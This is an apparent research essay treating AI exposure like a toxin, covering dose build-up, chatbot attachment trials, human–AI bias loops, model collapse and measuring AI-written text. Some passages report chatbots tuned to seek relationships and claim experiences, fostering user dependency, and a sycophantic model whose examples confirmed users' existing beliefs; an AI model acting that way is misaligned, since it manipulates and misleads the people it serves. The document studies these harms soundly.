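Suppose that a dose d arrives every τ days and that its effect has a half-life of h days. When the next dose arrives, a fraction r = 2^(−τ/h) of the previous one is left, along with r² of the one before that, and so on. Just after each dose, the total approaches

d(1 + r + r² + …) = d / (1 − 2^(−τ/h))

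With daily use, an effect that has a half-life of one day levels off at twice the effect of a single dose. If the half-life is 23 days, as in the washout example, it levels off at about 34 times the single-dose effect. The table also includes a half-life of 109 days, the longest implied by the persuasion studies.

| Half-life | Final level, daily use | Final level, weekly use | Share of the daily-use level reached in four weeks |
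|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 doses | 1 dose | 100% |
| 23 days | 34 doses | 5 doses | 57% |
| 109 days | 158 doses | 23 doses | 16% |

A four-week trial would therefore capture nearly all of a short-lived effect's build-up but only a sixth of the longest-lived one's.

The formula assumes additivity, meaning that every dose adds the same amount however many came before, and what is left of each dose fades independently of the others. This can't hold for every outcome. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, one conversation with an AI lowered belief in a misconception by 36.6 points on a 100-point scale, but three such conversations in a week can't lower it by 110 points.

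Suppose instead that each daily dose closes a tenth of the remaining distance to some maximum. With a 23-day half-life, the effect would settle at 79% of that maximum, whereas the additive formula would put it at more than three times the maximum. If each dose closed only a hundredth of the distance, the effect would settle at 25%, and the additive formula would give 34%. So the additive formula is tolerable for small effects but greatly overstates large ones. People may also get used to an AI system, or become more sensitive to it, and researchers can find out which only by exposing them repeatedly.

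### Build-up in a person

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute that come closest to a repeated-dose test. The researchers studied "relationship-seeking" behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

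To control the dose, they trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, a model with public weights. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations while it processes text. Adding this vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The team used five strengths from −1 to +1, with the unmodified model at 0. In a calibration study, 297 people rated how relationship-seeking the model was. Their ratings rose in proportion to the strength, and the coherence of the model's replies changed little.

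In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one strength, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people coming to like the cold ones more. People found the two about equally helpful throughout.

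Attachment grew over the same weeks. People with the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when a week's conversations ended. This sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster the warmer the model was, but people felt less understood by the model over time. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session.

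The rise in sadness is weaker evidence of accumulation than it looks. The repeated-dose formula predicts that an effect grows fastest at the start and then levels off, but the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The approaching end of the study could have caused much of the rise.

The comparison between one session and a month of sessions has a similar problem. After a month, people who had used the warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the cold ones, and their belief that AI is conscious was 4.9 points stronger. A single session made no detectable difference to either rating. However, the single-session group answered these questions a month after its only conversation, while the other group had just finished its last one. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the number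 of sessions with the effect of the time since the last one. A third group, with one session on the final day, would separate the two.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28. Researchers who tested only the strongest version and drew a straight line down to ordinary models would have underestimated the effect at moderate strengths. Toxicologists usually worry that extrapolating from high doses will overestimate the effect of lower ones.

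Over four weeks, the warm versions neither improved nor worsened health compared with the cold ones. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, which rules out a difference of 0.1 over that period. The trial can't show how either version compares with using no AI, because everyone had at least one session. People assigned to emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those assigned to politics. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the political conversations helped rather than that the emotional ones hurt, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two trials.

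Averages could also hide a vulnerable minority. About 23% of participants became sadder at the end of each week while liking the AI less, a pattern the team treats as a signal of dependency. Because weekly ratings are noisy, some people would show this pattern by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm version also came with emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11 people.

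MIT and OpenAI ran a trial of the same length, alongside an analysis of OpenAI's usage records. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

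People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, and someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a companion chatbot.

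Fang and colleagues found that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text for the same amount of time, and that these advantages faded with heavier use. Randomisation only partly protects this result, because it adjusts for time spent and the voices led people to talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort a comparison. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than choosing topics freely did, so one score can't replace the others.

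Neither trial randomised how much people used the AI. A better test of accumulation would randomly assign people to daily or weekly sessions and continue until the effects levelled off in both groups. If effects add up, daily users should show about twice the effect of weekly users when each session's effect has a half-life of one day, and more than six times when the half-life is 23 days.

### Magnification between people and models

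A bias could also grow as it passes from people to a model and back. Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) made this idea prominent with an experiment. Fifty people saw arrays of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified 65% of new arrays as sad.

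A new group then judged each array before seeing the network's answer. They started without a bias, but by the last block they answered "sad" 61% of the time. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

The bias, measured in percentage points above 50%, was 3 in the first group of people, 15 in the network and 11 in the second group. The network magnified the first group's bias fivefold, and the second group then took on about three quarters of the network's bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with 3% of them switched, it learned a bias of 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it classified every array as sad, because always giving the more common answer is the best strategy when the labels contain no other information. Human inconsistency therefore made the magnification worse. In another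 task, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the same kind of learning can also spread improvements.

The experiment ran the loop only once, which multiplied the human bias by about 3.7. Another round at the same rate would raise it to about 42 points, close to the maximum of 50. But nobody trained a second network to see whether that happens, and people working alone corrected much of their initial bias with practice. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the acquired bias lasts.

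In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) studied the errors people make just after they lose access to an AI. Students classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type. Students who received no warning misjudged 29% of those samples while they had the AI and 19% after the experimenters disconnected it. Those told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% and then 7%. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after the disconnection, so it is unclear how much of the warning's benefit lasts.

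A moderate bias can spread more than an extreme one. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased model almost exactly, but resisted when the bias was extreme. As with relationship-seeking, testing only the most extreme version would have missed the more influential one. The experiments did not test the paper's further claim that biases compound with each generation of models.

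Qiu, He and colleagues worked out when such a loop would run away. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), they model N − 1 users and one AI, all trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂. Users don't realise that the AI has learned from them, so they count their own opinions twice. The group still converges on the truth if

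(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ ≤ 1

but above that limit it becomes confident in something false. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Having a hundred million users may not make the condition easier to meet because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, an AI that learns from more people may give each of them less weight. If λ₁ shrinks to 1/(N − 1), the group goes wrong only when λ₂ is above 1, meaning that users trust the AI more than their own evidence. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

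Something like this double counting can happen to one person. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers. Of those shown random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those whose examples came from an ordinary GPT model. The model's examples were valid, but they tended to fit what users already believed, and users treated them as new evidence for those beliefs.

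Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT use. On their main measure, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards each of the three times a new model version arrived. But over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among heavy users followed individually, all six measures pointed to a loss, but only two were statistically significant. The team calls the evidence early-stage, and people could also have started using the site for different things when the model changed.

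Spiro looked for transmission on Metaculus, a forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what language models would have said, but their movement towards the true outcome explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one estimated. The second measurement also used the first forecast after 1 February 2023, two months after the launch, when few forecasters can have relied on a chatbot for long.

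Other experiments found little influence, or even a benefit. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people read a language model's arguments or debated with it, and their opinions hardly changed. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises work in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that mixed networks end up less polarised. Magnification is well established for some laboratory tasks, but nobody has shown it continuing over several rounds in a population.

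### Build-up in training data

Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues made this danger, called model collapse, widely known in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the two stages they distinguished. In early collapse, a model loses rare material, and in late collapse, its output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data.

The early stage results from sampling. If an expression appears in one sentence in a thousand and a model generates a thousand sentences, there is a 37% chance that none contains it. In that case, if the next model is trained only on those sentences and can only reproduce expressions in its training data, the expression is permanently lost. Over repeated rounds, rare expressions disappear one after another, while common ones survive for many rounds.

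In this example, each generation's data replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can keep their old data and add to it. They proved the difference for linear regression, a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship. If synthetic data replaces real data, the error after n generations is n times the initial error. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

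1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the initial error, and this sum never exceeds 1.65. Here accumulation is the remedy, because the original data stays in the pool and each new batch makes up a smaller share of it.

By 2026, researchers broadly agreed about the extreme case, in which models train only on synthetic data. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable in that case, and that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of the inevitability result for data that follow a bell curve, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

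*Context Collapse* also reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the more hopeful results, because an error can stay below a fixed limit forever and still stop falling as the developer adds data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions of collapse vary, and counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model whose error stops at 1.65 times the original could count as collapsed, although it never becomes useless. Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough and how large a loss counts as collapse.

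Developers also produce synthetic data deliberately, with tools such as the one described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), and they can check it before use. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes a method in which a strong model labels each new batch of selected questions, and the developer then retrains the same base model on all the data verified so far. This loop can improve a model because checking adds information that copying unchecked output does not.

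A sudden breakdown of AI models therefore seems unlikely while developers keep their older data and filter the new. A gradual loss of rare material is harder to rule out. A model could improve on average while getting worse at a minority dialect or an unusual style of argument, and an evaluation that reports only an overall score would not show it. Keeping real data in the mix also gets harder as AI writes more of the text online and people pick up its habits in their own writing.

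### Telling additive, synergistic and threshold effects apart

Šucha describes three models of combined exposure to several AI systems. In the additive model, the effects of each system add up. In the synergistic model, the systems amplify one another. In the threshold model, little happens until total exposure reaches a critical level.

An experiment could use six groups: no AI, a recommendation feed, a chatbot, both systems, a double dose of the feed and a double dose of the chatbot. If the effect of using both systems equals the sum of their separate effects, the additive model fits. A larger combined effect could mean either synergy or a threshold, and the double-dose groups are needed to tell these apart. The invented numbers below show points lost on an attention test, assuming that an hour of either system is equally potent.

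| Daily exposure | Additive | Synergistic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One hour of the feed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One hour of the chatbot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One hour of each | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Two hours of the feed | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Two hours of the chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 |

When two systems act synergistically, an hour of each does more damage than two hours of either one. This isn't true of a threshold effect, which depends only on total hours across both systems.

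In the yeast experiment, the chemicals' doses added up along a curve. Each chemical's effect was too small to detect on its own, but the mixture caused detectable harm, so researchers could easily mistake the pattern for a threshold or synergy. A zero in the threshold column could likewise be a small effect in a study with too few participants to detect it. To find a real threshold, researchers would need to test several doses of each system, with enough people at the low doses.

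The four-group design needs about 12,560 people for an 80% chance of detecting a departure from additivity of 0.1 standard deviations. That is four times as many as a two-group comparison needs to detect a difference of the same size. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest another complication, because a response that peaks at a moderate strength and then declines fits none of the three models.

Surveys could reach more people at lower cost, but heavy users of one system may also be heavy users of others, leaving few people who use only a feed or only a chatbot. Just to find them, researchers would need to know which systems each person uses, for how long, and how strongly each system tries to influence them.

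## Measuring how much AI a population is exposed to

Chemical regulators measure exposure in both the environment and the body. Inspectors sample air, water, soil and food for chemicals that people could take in. In the United States, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines a representative sample of about 5,000 people a year, and laboratories test participants' blood and urine for chemicals they have taken in and the breakdown products of those chemicals.

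Blood tests can reveal exposure that people don't report. Around 1990, 37% of American adults who didn't use tobacco told interviewers that they lived with a smoker or breathed smoke at work. But 88% of non-users had detectable blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Exposure to AI leaves no such marker in the body, so researchers have to estimate it from published text, surveys and usage records.

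### Ambient and personal exposure

Air-pollution researchers distinguish the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air from the amount each resident inhales, which depends on where that person lives and works. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the same distinction to AI. Personal exposure is a person's direct use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure is contact with AI-made content or decisions, whether or not the person uses AI, such as reading an AI-written article or filing an insurance claim that software decides.

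The boundary between use and ambient exposure is sometimes blurred. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that someone scrolling through a health feed has chosen to scroll but has not chosen how an algorithm ranks the posts. One person's use can also become other people's ambient exposure, as when somebody pastes a chatbot's answer into a group chat. This form of interference complicates comparisons between users and non-users.

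The paper proposes measuring an individual's exposure to AI along five dimensions. Access covers the person's devices, connection and skills. The tool portfolio is the AI systems they use and the channels they use to reach them. Intensity is how often and how long they use AI, and whether that is rising or falling. Purpose is what they use it for, such as work, health, entertainment or emotional support. Dependency is how much they rely on AI and how acceptable that reliance is in their surroundings.

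Parikh and colleagues illustrate these dimensions with a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but only 17% used AI for health. Among adults without a high-school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Health use followed a different pattern and was highest among Black adults (30%) and lowest among Hispanic adults (9%), though these two figures are rough because the subgroups are small. Asking only whether people use AI would not reveal such differences.

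### Estimating the AI share of a body of text

To measure ambient exposure through text, researchers only need to estimate the share of AI text in a large collection, which is easier than determining who wrote any particular document.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews at AI conferences. They collected reviews that people had written before ChatGPT, then gave a language model papers and review instructions and had it write reviews of its own. In each collection, they counted how many sentences contained each adjective. From these counts they could calculate how probable any sentence would be if a person had written it (P) or if AI had (Q). They treated the newer reviews as a mixture,

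(1 − α)P + αQ

where α is the AI share. They then looked for the α that made the sentences x₁, x₂, … in the newer reviews most probable, which is the one that maximises

Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

Finally, they tested the procedure on mixtures they had made themselves, where they knew the right answer.

A single word is enough to show why this works. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 11 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 2 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, about a tenth of them came from AI. In general, if the word's frequency is h in human text, a in AI text and f in the new collection,

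f = (1 − α)h + αa

α = (f − h) / (a − h)

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in peer reviews for the ICLR 2024 conference and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023. They found no significant sign of such changes in reviews for the *Nature* journals. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

The estimate is only as accurate as h and a. The value of a depends on which model the researchers choose and how they prompt it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, cite two mixture studies that produced estimates of 18% and 35% for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024. The value of h depends on whose writing serves as the human baseline, because a field whose writers have always used the word "intricate" often will look AI-written compared with a field where the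 word was rare. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) therefore makes each estimate twice, once with a pooled baseline and once with a separate baseline for each country and field. It also runs the comparison on papers from 2021, when the true AI share was close to zero.

### Excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) measures LLM-assisted writing with a method borrowed from studies of excess mortality. During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They used the difference to estimate the pandemic's toll without having to establish the cause of each death.

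Kobak and colleagues used word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts to estimate the minimum share of 2024 abstracts that had passed through a language model. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to get its expected frequency in 2024, and subtracted this from the observed frequency. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had passed through a language model. Combining 291 rarer style words raised this lower bound to 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%. For comparison, the same calculation with four words for COVID-19 gives 6.9% in 2021, when writing about the disease peaked.

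The gap f − h understates AI use because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of the chosen words, or only words its author would have used anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues correct for the second problem. Since a can't be larger than 1, the mixture formula gives

α ≥ (f − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, half of the abstracts in the study's sample contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected without AI. AI could only add the word to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the 17-point gap means that AI edited at least 17/67, or 25%, of the abstracts. This lower bound can be too low because some AI-edited abstracts don't contain "these". The study therefore used sets of words so large that nearly every AI-edited text should contain at least one, which brings the lower bound close to the true share. In simulations, the estimate was within two percentage points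 of the true share.

By this method, 89% of full biomedical papers from December 2025 show signs of AI writing or editing, compared with 52% for the whole of 2024. One edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count, so 89% is not the share of text that AI wrote. When Holzwarth and colleagues tested random 255-word passages instead, 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections showed such signs.

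The estimates for 2025 range from 28% for papers from the United Kingdom to 85% for those from South Korea. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting words that sound like a chatbot. The method will also become less accurate over time, because it counts authors as AI users if they have picked up AI vocabulary from their reading, and because the trend from before ChatGPT becomes a less reliable baseline every year.

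### News and the web

Most studies of newspapers and websites run a detector on each document, and the formula for α can also correct for the detector's errors. In that formula, h becomes the share of human documents that the detector flags, and a becomes the share of AI documents that it flags. If a detector flags 5% of human documents, 70% of AI documents and 18% of a new collection, the true AI share of that collection is (18 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 20%.

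*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used an elaborate version of this correction. The researchers took 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and treated nearly every flag on a page from before 2022 as a mistake. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites and 30% on .com sites.

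In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study from the polling organisation Pew, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same detector on English pages from the same archive. They found signs of AI in 10% of pages in July 2026, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English pages alone, more than three times Pew's overall figure.

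The estimates probably differ because Visokay and colleagues set the detector to count fainter signs of editing. Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of comparable English pages. Pew also didn't correct for AI text that the detector missed, but this explains little of the difference. The detector caught a little over 70% of AI writing in English test texts, so a correction would raise Pew's 10% only to about 13%.

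The interval that Visokay and colleagues give for their overall estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of what counts as AI text. The estimate depends mainly on one detector, since a second one used on English pages did little better than chance on real websites. The main detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of older bilingual pages and caught only 36% of AI text in a test with other languages. The upward trend in AI text is much more certain than its level.

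*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers. A manual check of 200 flagged articles found that 96.5% of authors hadn't disclosed any use of AI. Like the passive smokers in NHANES, readers of such articles can't report an exposure they don't know about.

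| What the researchers counted | Date | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers with any sign of AI writing | December 2025 | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| New articles in American newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9% | *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* |
| English web pages, old and new, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
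| Web pages in all languages, corrected | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |

### Release is not intake

The amount of AI content published doesn't measure how much of it people read or hear, just as a factory's emissions don't measure how much of a chemical people inhale. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of its uploads on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams. An estimate of listening based on peak-day uploads would have been too high by a factor of about 17 or more.

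Part of the reason is that new uploads compete with decades of older music. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the ratio could be quite different on a service that promotes them. Even the share of streams may overstate how much people listen to AI tracks, because up to 85% of those tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

Page counts on the web have the same problem. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by centrality, based on how many other important sites link to them, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central. Over the study period, the most central sites held about 4% of pages, but a reader who followed links at random would have spent about 30% of their time on them. Weighting pages this way is only a crude correction, because real readers arrive through search engines and feeds. Common Crawl also misses much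 of what people read. Pew Research Center warns that it probably underrepresents pages behind paywalls and logins, and Visokay and colleagues say their figures don't apply to social media.

A better measure would track what people read. Researchers could ask a representative panel to install software that records which pages they open and for how long, and then run a detector on those pages. This would still leave out decisions made by AI, such as credit scores or the order in which an emergency department sees patients. To measure those, researchers would need to know which institutions use such systems and how many people each one affects.

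### Traces in speech

If people absorb the habits of the AI text around them, their own speech might show it. Unscripted speech would then be the closest thing to a direct measure of what they have absorbed, since people don't have chatbots write it for them.

Early studies found hints of this. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words typical of AI had become more frequent in conference talks as well as abstracts, but speakers may have used AI to write their talks. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) reports that, in over a million hours of speech, words that ChatGPT favours became more common after November 2022.

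*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) used conversational podcasts about science and technology to try to exclude scripted speech. It compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with 11 million from after 2022, taking equal numbers of episodes from each podcast. On a weighted average, 20 words associated with AI became about 23% more frequent. Their synonyms became about 3% more frequent, which was not statistically significant.

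Individually, only five of the 20 words rose significantly, and two that chatbots often use, "crucial" and "realm", became significantly rarer. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too few for a reliable comparison. "Align" was one of the five that rose, but guests on a technology podcast may use it more simply because they now talk about aligning AI. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall change. Spoken vocabulary seems to be shifting a little, but it's a poor measure of exposure for now, partly because people can pick up a word from anyone, whereas cotinine comes almost entirely from nicotine.

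### Measuring personal use

Surveys are the easiest way to measure personal exposure, and the only one that readily includes people who don't use AI. According to a 2026 Pew survey cited by Bestvater and colleagues, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. NORC's figure from the year before was 57%, but it covered any personal use of generative AI, which is a broader category than chatbots, so the two surveys don't show that use fell.

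Other surveys measure what people use AI for. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). The 33% would include both someone who tried a companion once and someone who talks to one every night, so it is a poor measure of dose.

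People are also bad at estimating their own use. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison of survey answers with Facebook's records, in which people tended to overestimate the time they spent on the site and underestimate how often they visited. When asked about AI, some people will forget short exchanges or not realise that a language model wrote a search summary. Others may not want to admit that a chatbot wrote their essay.

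Random errors of this kind make a harm look smaller. Suppose each extra hour of daily use lowers a score on an attention test by 1 point, and people's true use varies with a standard deviation of one hour. If their reporting errors also have a standard deviation of one hour, a study that relies on their answers will find a loss of

1 × 1² / (1² + 1²) = 0.5 points per hour

Researchers can correct for errors in self-reported AI use if they know how large the errors are. The correction fails if the errors depend on the outcome, for instance if lonely people exaggerate how much they use an AI companion. Asking about yesterday rather than a typical week might help. NHANES interviewers similarly ask people to list everything they ate in the past 24 hours.

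Researchers can avoid relying on people's memory by asking volunteers to donate their conversation history, which many chatbots let users download. The file contains the full text and exact time of each conversation, so researchers can work out what the person was using the chatbot for. However, people who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse, and volunteers can delete embarrassing conversations first. A file from one provider also omits the person's use of other chatbots.

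A logging app on a phone can record how long each chatbot is open, whichever company runs it, and can confirm that some people use none. It usually can't show whether someone is asking about homework or a divorce, and it misses AI built into other programs or used on a different device. The most practical design is probably a representative survey in which some participants also install a logging app and donate their chat histories. Researchers could compare those participants' records with their survey answers and use the differences to adjust everyone else's answers.

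AI companies hold the most detailed records of AI use, and these records can reveal a good deal about harm. But they lack a population denominator, the total number of people, both users and non-users, among whom that use occurs. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these records to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in a country of 100 million people, and 2 million of those users are heavy users. A year later it has 20 million users, of whom 3 million are heavy users. The company's records would show heavy use falling from 20% to 15% of users, even though it rose from 2% to 3% of the population. These counts assume that each person has one account and doesn't share it. Someone with accounts at two companies will appear in both companies' records, and a family that shares an account will look like one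 heavy user.

### What an exposure record should contain

Measurements also have to be comparable between studies. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2026), Tempest-Walters gives the example of early cholesterol tests, which had so much error and bias that researchers couldn't validly compare populations. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then set up a common reference method for more than 500 laboratories, which made it possible to link cholesterol reliably to heart disease. AI studies have no common unit yet. Some count minutes, while others count messages, sessions or days.

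Tempest-Walters proposes eight standard fields for recording how professionals use AI advice. They include the task, the AI's conclusion and reasons, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the expert overrode the advice. The fields would suit a hospital or bank that wants to find where its AI's advice is weak, but they don't record how much AI a person has been exposed to over months.

A record of a person's exposure would need a stable pseudonym for the person, the time, length and purpose of each session, the system used, the exact model version, and settings such as voice or memory. The version matters because a company can update a model overnight for millions of people, which changes their exposure even if they still use it for the same ten minutes a day. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warmer and colder versions of the same model for the same scheduled sessions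 ended up with different levels of attachment. They would have appeared equally exposed in a log that recorded only minutes. For ambient exposure, the record should show whether a person saw the content, and whether AI wrote it, edited it or selected it for display.

Recording the model version also helps researchers measure past exposure later. NHANES freezes spare samples for the same purpose, so that laboratories can test them for chemicals that nobody had thought to look for. If researchers begin to suspect a trait such as flattery in 2030, they could measure it in the models people used in 2026 and work out each person's past dose, but only if the old logs name the model version and the company has kept that version in working order.

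## Archives and unexposed groups as a baseline

A researcher in 2030 could use old logs and old models to work out how much AI people used in 2026. To find out how it affected them, the researcher would also need to know what people were like beforehand. By the time anyone suspects a slow harm, it is too late to start recording that baseline. In two of the best-known chemical cases, scientists got their baseline from material others had kept for unrelated reasons.

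### Eggshells and DDT

In the 1950s, broken eggs became common in the nests of British peregrine falcons. In *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, Ratcliffe (1967) counted three cases of breakage in 109 nests from 1904 to 1950 and 47 in 168 nests from 1951 to 1966.

To find out whether the shells had changed, and when, Ratcliffe turned to museum collections. The eggs there are empty shells with a tiny drilled hole, and he couldn't break them to measure their thickness. As *How Museums Saved The Peregrine Falcon* (2017) explains, he weighed each shell instead and corrected for the egg's size:

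shell index = weight in milligrams / (length × breadth in millimetres)

An egg 50 millimetres long and 40 wide, with a shell weighing 3,800 milligrams, has an index of 1.9. An egg of the same size with an index of 1.54 has a shell that is 19% lighter, and so probably thinner.

Ratcliffe's 1970 study, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*, reports average losses in relative eggshell weight of 19.1% for British peregrines, 17.2% for sparrowhawks and 9.9% for golden eagles. In peregrines and sparrowhawks, the change began in 1946–47, just as DDT was coming into wide use. Egg collections may understate the thinning, because the thinnest shells could have broken before anyone collected them.

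Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found the same pattern in the United States. In three species whose numbers had collapsed, shells had thinned by 19% or more, starting in 1947. The Field Museum's *Eggshells, DDT, Collections, and Study Design* highlights their control groups. Hickey and Anderson measured peregrine eggs from islands off British Columbia, where they expected little DDT, and eggs of Californian hawks, owls and golden eagles, which hunted land mammals and so took in less DDT than birds that fed on aquatic prey. Neither group showed significant thinning. If the way museums stored old eggs had caused the apparent thinning, these birds' shells should have shown it too.

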